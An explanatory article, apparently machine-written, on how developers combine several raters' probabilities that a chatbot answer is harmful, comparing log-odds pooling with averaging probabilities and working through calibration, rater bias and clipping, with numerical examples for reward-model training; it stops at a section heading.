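# Pooling raters' harm probabilities in log-odds before training a reward model, and what extremising does to yes/no harm labels

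## Harm judgments as probabilities, and what it means for them to be calibrated

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. Some raters decide whether an answer is harmful, and others choose the better of two answers. Their judgments become training data for a second model that can score new answers. Most projects collect only yes/no answers or choices, but a rater can also give a probability, and a developer then has to combine several raters' probabilities into one. One method, borrowed from forecasting, is to convert each probability to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), average those, and convert back. Forecasters who pool this way often push the result further towards 0 or 1, which they call extremising. Whether either step suits harm judgments depends first on what the raters' numbers are probabilities of.

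In an invented example, a user writes that a cough has lasted three weeks and asks what to take for it. The chatbot recommends hot tea with honey and rest, and does not mention a doctor. Five raters put the probability that the answer is harmful at 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. If they could only answer yes or no, with a threshold of 0.5, two of the five would flag it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters, as a group, labelled the exchange unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

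### From five ratings to a reward model

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, or logit, are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.30 | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 3 to 2 | +0.41 |
| 0.70 | 7 to 3 | +0.85 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | +4.60 |

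The log-odds scale is unbounded, and it stretches the regions near probabilities of 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds back to probabilities. The five log-odds for the tea answer average −0.95, which converts to a probability of 0.28.

That 0.28 can serve directly as a training target for a harm classifier, a model that reads a text and returns a probability of harm. Such a target is called a soft label, while a hard label is exactly 0 or 1. The classifier computes a single number of any size, which the sigmoid turns into a probability, so training on the tea answer pulls that number towards −0.95. Graded outputs seem to match human judgments better than binary ones, though the evidence is modest. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues,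 2026) compared the classifier WildGuard with human harm ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. WildGuard's probabilities differed from the human ratings by 0.364 on average, its yes/no labels by 0.403, and random guesses by 0.386. On these mostly borderline prompts, the hard labels therefore did worse than chance, and the probabilities did only a little better than chance.

A reward model returns a score for an answer, and the score has no fixed range. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final output layer and attaching a part that produces one number. They fit it to comparisons between pairs of answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The link between scores and comparisons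 is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from an older form, in which every item has a positive strength s and A beats B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). The odds are then s_A/s_B, and substituting s = e^r, where r is the item's reward, makes the log-odds r_A − r_B. A difference in reward is therefore a log-odds, which is one reason to pool raters' probabilities on that scale.

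Suppose a second answer to the cough question adds that three weeks is long enough to see a doctor, and the raters' pooled probability that it is the better answer is 0.80. The reward model should then score it 1.39 higher than the tea answer. The scores could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, because comparisons determine only the difference between scores. The harm classifier's scale, by contrast, has a fixed zero at a probability of one half. A developer who wants harm to count in the reward can subtract the classifier's log-odds from the helpfulness score, but any error in the pooled harm probability of 0.28 then affects what the chatbot learns to say.

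### Calibration needs an outcome

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, introduces calibration with the weather: of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out rainy. For harm the definition runs the same way. Probabilities are calibrated if, of the items given probability p, a share p turns out to be harmful:

P(harmful | stated probability = p) = p, for every p

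If a calibrated pool assigns 0.28 to 200 answers, about 56 of them should turn out harmful. A single answer can't show whether 0.28 was right, so a tester has to group many answers by stated probability and check whether the share that turned out harmful in each group matches it.

Calibration is useful in a rater who can also tell harmful items from harmless ones, but a rater can be perfectly calibrated without that ability. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and always answers "cat" with probability 0.7. Its calibration error is zero, but it has learned nothing about any picture. Likewise, a rater who knows that 5% of a collection is harmful (the base rate) can write 0.05 on every item and be perfectly calibrated.

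A weather forecaster can check a probability against whether it rained, but a rater has no such outcome to check. Nobody will learn what the user did about the cough, and one user's recovery would be weak evidence about whether the answer was harmful. Raters' probabilities therefore need a substitute outcome that counts as "turns out to be harmful". At least three are in use, and people often don't state which one they are using.

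### Three things the number could be a probability of

**The outcome can be the ruling of a careful adjudication.** The developer has a written policy and uses a slower, more trusted procedure to rule on a sample of items, such as a panel of clinicians who read the policy and debate each case. A rater's 0.30 then means a 30% chance that the panel would find the answer in breach. Testing calibration is straightforward but expensive, because the panel must rule on a few hundred items so that the developer can count how often it finds a breach at each stated probability.

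The ruling may not fully deserve that role. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that expert "gold labels" are proxies for a truth that may be unknown or contested, and that annotators can agree with each other while all misreading the concept in the same way. Experts may also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

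This disagreement seems to reflect different standards, not carelessness. On the scale for how well an answer marked the limits of what an AI can offer, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, while the lenient one was content if the answer pointed towards professional help. Pooled probabilities calibrated to one rater's judgments would therefore be badly miscalibrated to the other's.

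Yet clinicians can agree on similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk with grades such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and reached an inter-rater reliability of about 0.77. The rating scheme evidently strongly affects agreement. A developer who wants to use rulings as outcomes should first have two panels rule on some of the same items.

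A harm probability can mean **the share of a population that would call the item harmful**. On this reading, there is no fact about whether the tea answer is harmful beyond what people think of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat preferences between two answers this way: the probability is a proportion of the population, and each label is a random draw from it. A harm judgment is then checked against the yes or no of a new person drawn at random or, for a single item, against the result of a poll. Small polls are imprecise. If the true share is 40%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with five respondents and about 4 with 123.

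Treating the majority vote of such a poll as the truth changes the target again. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a toy dataset in which, for one cluster of points, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. A standard recalibration to majority labels cut the model's average calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against labels drawn from individual annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

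The adjudication and population-share readings can give very different probabilities for the same item. If the policy forbids health advice without a referral for any symptom older than two weeks, a panel will almost certainly rule against the tea answer, while perhaps a third of the public would object to it. A rater could honestly write 0.95 with the panel in mind and 0.35 with the public in mind. If the instructions say only "how likely is this to be harmful?", five raters may split between the two readings, and then their average estimates neither. Some raters will instead judge how harmful the item is. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rated 150 prompts on a scale from 0 for completely benign to 100 for maximum potential harm. A rating of 60 on that scale describes the degree of harm, so dividing it by 100 does not give a probability.

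The probability in the Bradley-Terry formula can be read as the strength of one person's preference, meaning how likely that person is to make the same choice on another occasion. Someone who strongly prefers A picks it nearly every time, while someone who is almost indifferent picks it slightly more than half the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). If each choice were an independent draw with probability p for the favoured side, and ties are left aside, the rate of agreement would be p² + (1 − p)², which puts p at about 0.85 and 0.71. Stronger preferences were more consistent, as one would hope, but the sample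 is tiny, and p is well below 1 even for "much better".

Repeating a question can also mislead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer it. But the rater may also have no view, or may be reacting to the order of the answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

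How often people prefer one response to another does not show how much the difference matters to them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. People would choose either improvement almost every time, so Bradley-Terry assigns both about the same gap in reward. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay for an improvement, which does measure strength of preference. But calibration in the sense above does not apply to their answers, because a sum of money is not the probability of an event.

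Here h is an item's true probability of being harmful under the developer's stated definition, and θ = ln(h/(1 − h)) is its log-odds. If that definition is a population share, h is that share. If it is adjudication, a panel gives each item a single verdict, so h has to be the fraction the panel would find harmful among all answers that look the same on the information raters have.

### Why raters disagree

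The spread from 0.05 to 0.70 on the tea answer could have several causes, which call for different treatment. Oesterling and colleagues name three: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. They studied DICES, a public set of 350 chatbot conversations, each with labels from 123 people and a gold label from safety experts. For each rater, they fitted a short list of readable rules that reproduced the rater's labels, such as "the user mentions X and the model changes the subject", and compared that list with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

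Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is an error on any of the three targets. It makes raters flag too much, and adding more raters who make the same mistake will not average it away.

Other raters objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without refusing or correcting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. When the target is an adjudicated label, this gap leaves the outcome unsettled, and a rater who gives 0.5 may understand what the answer does but be unsure what the policy means. If the policy is then amended, h changes for every item the amendment affects, and a pool that was calibrated before may no longer be. When the target is a poll, ambiguity leads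 respondents to answer different questions, so the share depends on the wording.

Raters also disagree because their values differ. In one conversation a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If the probability is about how the case would be adjudicated, the policy has already settled the question, so a developer should measure and correct the bias of a rater who disagrees with it. If it is about a population share, that rater's view is part of what the developer set out to count, so it matters who the raters are. A panel of five graduates would probably overstate how many people object to the tea. If it is about one person's preference, there is nothing to reconcile, because two people can have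 different preferences.

Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it will follow. Their rules identify what raters disagree about but not why, so assigning causes to the disagreements still takes interpretation. Language models also disagree when used as raters. On another safety dataset, any two of the five models they tried gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the items. Harvey and colleagues add impossibility as a cause, and it partly applies to the tea item, because nobody can tell from the text whether the cough comes from a cold or from something worse.

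Much of the disagreement between raters is only about how strict to be. In *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for harms to disabled people, the median harm rating ranged from 2 for the most lenient of four raters to 4 for the strictest, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The simplest model of such a rater's log-odds is θ plus a constant offset, which is positive for someone who flags too readily and negative for someone who flags too seldom. The offset is an error if the goal is to predict an adjudicated verdict. But if the goal is to estimate a population share, a developer shouldn't subtract the offsets, because the population includes strict and lenient people and removing their differences would change the share being measured.

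## How averaging in log-odds works and how it differs from averaging probabilities

Suppose n raters give probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that an answer is harmful. The developer assigns each rater a weight, w₁, …, wₙ, and the weights are never negative and sum to 1. Log-odds pooling then finds the pooled probability p* from

ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

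p*/(1 − p*) = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ

With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the n raters' odds, which is the nth root of their product. Some writers therefore call the method the geometric mean of odds, and others call it logarithmic pooling. The odds from the five raters of the tea answer were 1/19, 1/9, 3/7, 3/2 and 7/3. Their product is 1/114, and its fifth root is 0.388, which corresponds to a probability of 0.28, as before. If the developer trusted the rater who said 0.05 twice as much as each of the others, that rater would get a weight of 1/3 and the other four would get 1/6 each, and the pooled probability would fall to 0.22.

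The obvious alternative is to average the probabilities themselves, known as the linear opinion pool. For the tea answer, this gives 0.35. When all the raters are on the same side of 0.5, the log-odds pool is always at least as far from 0.5 as the average probability, and the gap between the two grows as some raters' probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that two cleaning products are safe to store together. One rater, who knows no chemistry, puts the probability of harm at 10%. The other, a chemist, is nearly sure the advice is fine.

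| Reports | Probability averaging | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% and 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% |

When the chemist's report drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average of the probabilities barely changes, but log-odds pooling cuts the pooled probability to about a third. Whether that cut is justified depends on how well calibrated the chemist is at such small probabilities. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) consider reports of 0.1% and 50%, which pool to about 3% in log-odds and average to about 25%. They argue that if both experts are calibrated, the first must have strong evidence and the second has none either way, so a confident pooled forecast is sensible. But if the chemist chose 0.01% over 0.1% arbitrarily, the pooled probability still falls by about two-thirds, with no evidence behind the change.

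### Averaging the evidence

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains why log-odds are a natural scale for pooling. By Bayes' rule, a rater who learns something multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is harmful than if it is harmless. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

rater's log-odds = prior log-odds + strength of the rater's evidence

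If all the raters start from the same prior, the mean of their log-odds is that prior plus the average strength of their evidence.

Suppose two raters know that 10% of the answers in a collection are harmful, which is odds of 1 to 9. One notices that an answer lacks a warning, an omission nine times as common in harmful answers as in harmless ones, so this rater reaches even odds and gives a probability of 0.50. The other overlooks the omission and gives 0.10. Averaging in log-odds gives odds of 1 to 3, or 0.25, which one rater would reach from evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the square root of 9. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.30. Someone with both raters' information would say 0.50, so both methods understate the evidence here, which is partly why forecasters extremise.

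Log-odds pooling also has a guarantee about log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A developer who picked one of these two raters at random would expect a log loss of 1.498 if the answer is harmful and 0.399 if it is harmless. Using the log-odds pool of 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.112 in either case. Using the average of 0.30 lowers it by 0.294 if the answer is harmful but 0.043 if it is harmless. Neyman and Roughgarden had shown in earlier work that no other pool guarantees a larger improvement over a randomly picked rater across both outcomes. The result is relevant to harm labels because developers commonly train classifiers with log loss, but a randomly picked rater is a weak standard of comparison.

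### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose the five raters of the tea answer now read the user's next message, which mentions weight loss. They all agree that such a message is four times as probable if the answer was harmful as if it was not. Each rater's log-odds rise by ln 4, or 1.39, so the mean also rises by 1.39, and the pooled probability goes from 0.28 to 0.61. The result is the same if the developer pools first and then updates. Averaging probabilities instead gives 0.57 if the raters update first and 0.68 if the developer pools first.

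Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, call a method externally Bayesian if the order of pooling and updating makes no difference, a term they credit to Madansky. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the only such method is log-odds pooling with weights that sum to 1. If the weights summed to 2, the message about weight loss would count twice. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, shows that the weights must sum to 1 for information that every member receives. When only one member receives the information, each weight has to be 1, and no single method handles both kinds of information correctly.

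For a single yes/no question, though, log-odds pooling is not the only method with this property. Dietrich's theorems assume more than two possible states of the world, and with only two, the median has the property as well. The median report on the tea answer is 0.30, and it becomes 0.63 after the message, whether the raters' reports are updated before or after taking the median.

Probability averaging can also satisfy external Bayesianity if the weights are allowed to change. A rater who thought harm likely gave a higher probability to the message that arrived, and so deserves more weight afterwards. If the developer multiplies each rater's weight by the probability of the message under that rater's view, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, updating first also gives 0.68. This is the right procedure if one rater's view is correct and the developer is learning whose. External Bayesianity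 is therefore a good reason to prefer log-odds pooling only when new information about an item gives little evidence about which raters to trust.

### Mennen's objections

Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, thinks that log-odds pooling is never correct. His first argument concerns three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. The first of three experts gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. The experts' odds for A are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3, and the geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. B and C also come out at 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97% instead of 100%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives each event one third, so the total is 100%.

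A reader replied in the comments that one can rescale the three numbers to sum to 1. Sevilla (2021), in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, points out that pooling the three-way distributions directly also gives a third each, and attributes the mismatch to merging B and C into "not A" before pooling. The geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is 0.315 for each of A, B and C, so B and C add up to 0.630. Merging them first gives "not A" a geometric mean of 0.655, which lowers A's share from a third to 32.5%.

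Mennen answered that the probability of A then depends on which other questions the experts were asked. Pooling B and C separately can raise that probability but never lower it, so a developer could predict the change without learning anything about A. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg accept this dependence as part of the method, and they define the method only relative to a chosen list of mutually exclusive possibilities.

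None of this affects a single question with the answers "harmful" and "not harmful". If the log-odds pool for harmful is 0.28, the pool for harmless is 0.72, because swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of every log-odds. It does matter if the policy has several exclusive categories of harm. Suppose two raters divide their probabilities as follows:

| | Health harm | Privacy harm | Harmless |
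|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Second rater | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds pooling over all three | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Probability averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both raters think there is an even chance that the answer is harmful, but the three-way pool gives a probability of 0.28. The lower figure can be right, as in a similar example from Neyman, where a monster is hiding under one of three beds and two people have each looked under a different bed and found nothing. Log-odds pooling gives the third bed a probability of 94.6%, while averaging probabilities gives about 50%. Likewise, 0.28 would be sensible if each rater had ruled out a different kind of harm, the first by checking that the personal details in the answer were fictional and the second by checking the medical advice. But if they saw the same fault and put it in different categories, the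 fall from 0.50 to 0.28 is an error.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that when there are more than two possibilities, weighted averages of probabilities are the only pooling methods that keep a unanimous opinion unchanged and make the result for each event depend only on the probabilities people gave that event. They add that these averages resist manipulation by whoever draws up the list of events. With log-odds pooling over categories, by contrast, a developer could lower the pooled probability of harm just by splitting a category in two.

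A developer who wants log-odds pooling can avoid most of this by asking "is it harmful at all?" as a separate question, pooling those answers separately, and then asking a yes/no question about each kind of harm. The pooled probabilities for the different kinds won't add up properly, but the one for "harmful at all" will never be lower than the one for any single kind, as long as no rater gave "harmful at all" a lower probability than that kind.

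### When one rater is right and nobody knows which

Mennen's second argument applies fully to a yes/no question. Suppose one of the five raters of the tea answer gives a calibrated probability that uses all the available information, the other four add nothing, and the developer has no idea which rater is which. Each rater has a one-in-five chance of being the informed one, so the probability of harm is the plain average of their probabilities, 0.35.

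Raters of chatbot answers can be in roughly this position. If the instructions are ambiguous and the panel will later settle on one of two readings, ratings based on the other reading contribute nothing. Similarly, if there were an even chance that the rater who said 10% for the cleaning products was the one to believe, it would be unsafe to use 0.33%. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so a developer weighing that risk should use about 5%.

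Commenters offered counterexamples to Mennen's claim that log-odds pooling is never right. One suggested a case where each expert reports the true log-odds plus random noise. Mennen replied that this fails even with a single expert, because a noisy report should not be taken at face value. The commenter withdrew the example but noted that the noise in the log-odds would average out across many experts, which matters for raters whose biases point in opposite directions.

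Another reader simulated a probability that starts at one half and moves at random as information arrives. The probability is a martingale, meaning that its current value is always the best forecast of its later values. Each expert looks at it once, at a random moment, and reports its value, and nobody knows who looked last. All the experts are calibrated, but those who looked later know more, and their reports tend to be further from one half. Log-odds pooling gives extreme reports more influence, and it beat probability averaging across a wide range of settings, by a larger margin when the probability moved more sharply. Mennen at first thought the experts were overconfident, then accepted that he had misread the model and granted that log-odds pooling won there for good reasons.

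That result depends on starting from a probability of one half, and in most collections of chatbot answers the harmful share is far from half. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful. One rater, calibrated but uninformed, gives that base rate every time, while another says 40% and has presumably seen some evidence of harm. Log-odds pooling gives 7.6% and probability averaging gives 20.5%, so here log-odds pooling gives a result closer to the less informed rater's estimate. Mennen makes a similar point about two experts forecasting twenty coin flips. One gives every possible sequence the same tiny probability, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second is claiming special knowledge, although 10% is the less extreme number. The simulation's author considered such models weak evidence and thought the choice should rest on data, which on yes/no forecasting questions have mostly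 favoured log-odds pooling.

### How far one rater can move the pool

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one of ten equally weighted raters can never move an average of probabilities by more than 0.1. Log-odds are unbounded, so one extreme rater can move an average of log-odds much further, which is Mennen's third objection. If nine raters say 0.60 and the tenth says one in a million, averaging in log-odds gives a pooled probability of 0.27. If the tenth says one in a billion, it gives 0.15. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.54 in both cases.

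Neyman and Roughgarden build a similar case with two experts, one of whom gives a vanishingly small probability to something that then happens. The pool's log loss can be arbitrarily large, and no later success makes up for it. They rule out such cases by assuming that the experts are calibrated, or at least that nobody understates a probability by more than a fixed factor. There is no guarantee that paid raters meet either condition.

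When harm is rare, one careless rater can also distort an average of probabilities. If nine raters say 0.001 and the tenth carelessly says 0.90, the average is 0.091, about 90 times what the other nine said. Averaging in log-odds gives 0.0025. One of Mennen's readers used the example of a lottery ticket. Nine people know that the chance of winning is one in a hundred million, the tenth says one in ten, and the average makes the ticket look like a good buy. Someone replied that the best method depends on context, and that a trimmed median, which protects against stray reports at either end, would do far better when a few people are known to be badly wrong.

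The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so a single report of 0 makes the pooled probability 0 whatever the other raters report. A single 1 likewise makes it 1, and if one rater reports 0 and another reports 1, the pooled probability is undefined. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) defend letting a single 0 decide the result when everyone starts from the same prior and learns only true things. An expert who reports 0 has then learned that the event is impossible, and the group should believe it. But a rater who drags a slider to 0 usually means only that the answer looks fine.

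The usual repair is to clip the reports before pooling. The developer picks a small number ε, raises every report below ε to ε, and lowers every report above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The choice of ε matters more than one might expect. Suppose the first rater of the tea answer had said 0 instead of 0.05:

| ε | Log-odds pool for the tea answer |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| No clipping | 0 |

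Averaging the probabilities gives 0.34 in every case. A sensible ε can be estimated from items on which a panel has already ruled. If 8 of 400 answers that raters marked 0 turn out to be harmful, the probability of harm given a 0 is about 0.02, and ε should be about the same. Clipping at 0.01 also limits how far one of five equally weighted raters can move the pool to 1.84 in log-odds. However, clipping discards real knowledge. The chemist's 0.1% and 0.01% would both become 1%, and pooling either with the other rater's 10% would give 3.2%.

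### A population that is split

If the target is the share of a population that would call an answer harmful, strong disagreement among raters may be exactly what the developer wants to measure. Suppose 70% of people put the probability that an answer is harmful at 0.95, and the other 30% put it at 0.05. Then

probability averaging: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

log-odds pooling: 0.7 × 2.94 + 0.3 × (−2.94) = 1.18, which converts to 0.76

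If people have to answer yes or no with a threshold of 0.5, 70% will say "harmful". If each person instead says "harmful" with the probability they stated, the expected share is 68%, because the chance that a randomly chosen person says it is the average of everyone's individual chances. Probability averaging is close to the answer on either assumption, and log-odds pooling is too high. The gap widens as people become surer of themselves, although the number on each side stays the same:

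| The two groups say | Probability averaging | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

Log-odds pooling counts the majority's confidence as evidence that the answer really is harmful. If the goal is instead to estimate the share of people who consider the answer harmful, their confidence doesn't matter once everyone has decided.

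A rater might instead be estimating what other people would say. Pettigrew and Weisberg's work on coin tosses suggests that averaging probabilities often suits this case too. If two people have watched separate, equally long runs of tosses, the average of their predictions for the next toss is close to the frequency of heads across both runs. Similarly, suppose each of ten raters knows the views of a separate group of 100 people. In seven of the groups, 95 people would call the answer harmful, and in the other three, only 5 would. In total, 680 of the 1,000 people would call it harmful, which is again 0.68.

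Dietrich and List make much the same distinction. They find that averaging probabilities can be justified as a fair representation of people's opinions but not as a way of combining their evidence, for which they favour geometric or multiplicative methods. If an adjudication panel is going to rule on the answer, the best estimate for the 70/30 split depends on why the raters disagree. If they noticed different things in the text, 0.76 may even be too cautious. But if they read an ambiguous policy in two ways, and the panel is as likely to side with any one rater as with any other, 0.68 is the better estimate.

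## When raters' opposite biases cancel and when they do not

When the goal is to predict a panel's rulings, log-odds pooling can cancel raters' strictness and leniency exactly, provided these errors take a certain form. With a slope and noise added to the constant offset, rater i reports

log-odds of harm = aᵢ + bᵢθ + noise

As before, θ is the item's true log-odds of harm and aᵢ is the rater's offset. The slope bᵢ measures how strongly the rater responds to changes in θ. The noise averages zero and covers whatever varies from item to item, such as tiredness or a misread sentence. Psychologists call this the linear-in-log-odds model. *Causal Support* (2021), a study of how people infer causes from charts, uses the slope to measure sensitivity to the evidence and the intercept to measure bias.

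An offset of +1.5 multiplies the odds of harm by 4.5 on every item. Misjudging how common harm is can give a rater an offset, because Bayes' rule adds the same prior log-odds to every judgment. A rater who thinks 19% of answers are harmful when only 5% are, but weighs the evidence in each answer correctly, has an offset of almost exactly +1.5. A slope of 0.5 means the rater's log-odds move only half as far as they should.

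Averaging the raters' log-odds gives

pooled log-odds = (mean offset) + (mean slope) × θ + (average noise)

If the mean offset is 0, the mean slope is 1 and the noise has almost averaged out, the pool returns θ. The pooled probability is then h, so the pool is calibrated even if no individual rater is. For example, two raters with slopes of 0.6 and 1.4 are both wrong on nearly every item, but their slopes average to 1. With unequal weights, the same conditions apply to the weighted means.

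### Two raters who lean in opposite directions

An item with h = 0.10 has a θ of −2.20. A rater with an offset of +1.5 reports log-odds of −0.70, or 33%. A rater with an offset of −1.5 reports −3.70, or 2.4%. The two log-odds average −2.20, which converts back to 10%, while the two probabilities average 18%.

| True probability h | Rater with offset +1.5 | Rater with offset −1.5 | Log-odds pooling | Probability averaging |
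|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% | 8.7% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% | 2.4% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.22% | 1% | 2.3% |

At h = 0.10 the two raters' errors are equal in size in log-odds, but the first rater is 23 percentage points too high and the second is less than 8 points too low, because a probability can't fall below zero. At h = 0.5 the errors are equal in size on both scales, so both methods return 50%. As harm becomes rarer, the average of these two raters' probabilities approaches 2.35 times the true value. The choice of method therefore matters most where harm is rare, as it is in most collections of chatbot answers.

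Removing noise takes more raters. Suppose the true log-odds in a collection follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each rater has no offset, a slope of 1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Only about 36% of the items that a single rater puts at 50% are harmful, because high reports are rare and many of them come from ordinary items on which the noise happened to be positive. The share rises to about 46% for items with a pooled estimate of 50% from five raters, and to 49% with 25 raters.

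### When the leanings don't balance

If a third rater also has an offset of +1.5, the mean offset becomes +0.5, and the pool gives 15% for the item whose true probability is 10%. Two hundred raters with an offset of +1.5 and a hundred with an offset of −1.5 also give 15%. A developer could restore the balance by giving the lenient rater half the total weight, but would first have to know each rater's bias.

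There is little reason to assume, without checking, that raters' opposite biases cancel. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested whether economists' collective forecasts could have come from forecasters whose errors centre on the truth. For 85% of the collective forecasts, this was unlikely (p < 0.05). The crowd beat every individual in only about 2% of cases, against about 16% for simulated forecasters without bias. The economists forecast quantities, not probabilities of harm, but they get much better feedback than raters, who seldom learn how a panel ruled.

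A larger crowd mainly removes noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of bias, noise and missing information in four years of geopolitical forecasts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. Averaging untrained forecasters' probabilities improved the score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by 0.02 by adding bias and diluting information. Going from 5 forecasters to 75 improved the score only slightly more and did not remove the averages' bias towards 0.5. Satopää and colleagues also point out that nobody can estimate bias from one set of predictions without outcomes.

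Even if leanings balance across all the raters a developer might hire, they may not cancel on an item that only three of them rate. Suppose the offsets across all these raters average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The mean offset of three randomly chosen raters then has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58. For an item with h = 0.10, about two-thirds of such trios would give a pooled probability between 6% and 17%.

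| Raters chosen at random | Range of the pool for about two-thirds of groups, h = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% to 23% |
| 3 | 6% to 17% |
| 10 | 7% to 13% |
| 100 | 9% to 11% |

If the same three raters label every item, their average bias shifts all the items in the same direction. A developer who can afford only three ratings per item is safer assigning three new raters to each one, because the shift then varies from item to item and acts as noise with no common direction.

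### Raters who add no information

Some raters always answer 50%, perhaps because they don't understand the task or want to finish quickly. Such a rater has an offset and a slope of 0. Adding one to the pair with offsets of +1.5 and −1.5 leaves the mean offset at 0 but lowers the mean slope to two-thirds. The pool now gives 19% for an item at 10%, and 81% for an item at 90%. Replacing the uninformative rater helps, but hiring more people in the same proportions doesn't.

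A rater who always gives the base rate dilutes the pool in a similar way. If that rate is 10% and a second rater reports θ exactly, the pooled probability for an item with h = 0.50 is 25%. Half of the items pooled to 25% are harmful, so the pool is miscalibrated even though both raters are calibrated.

### Offsets that change with the topic

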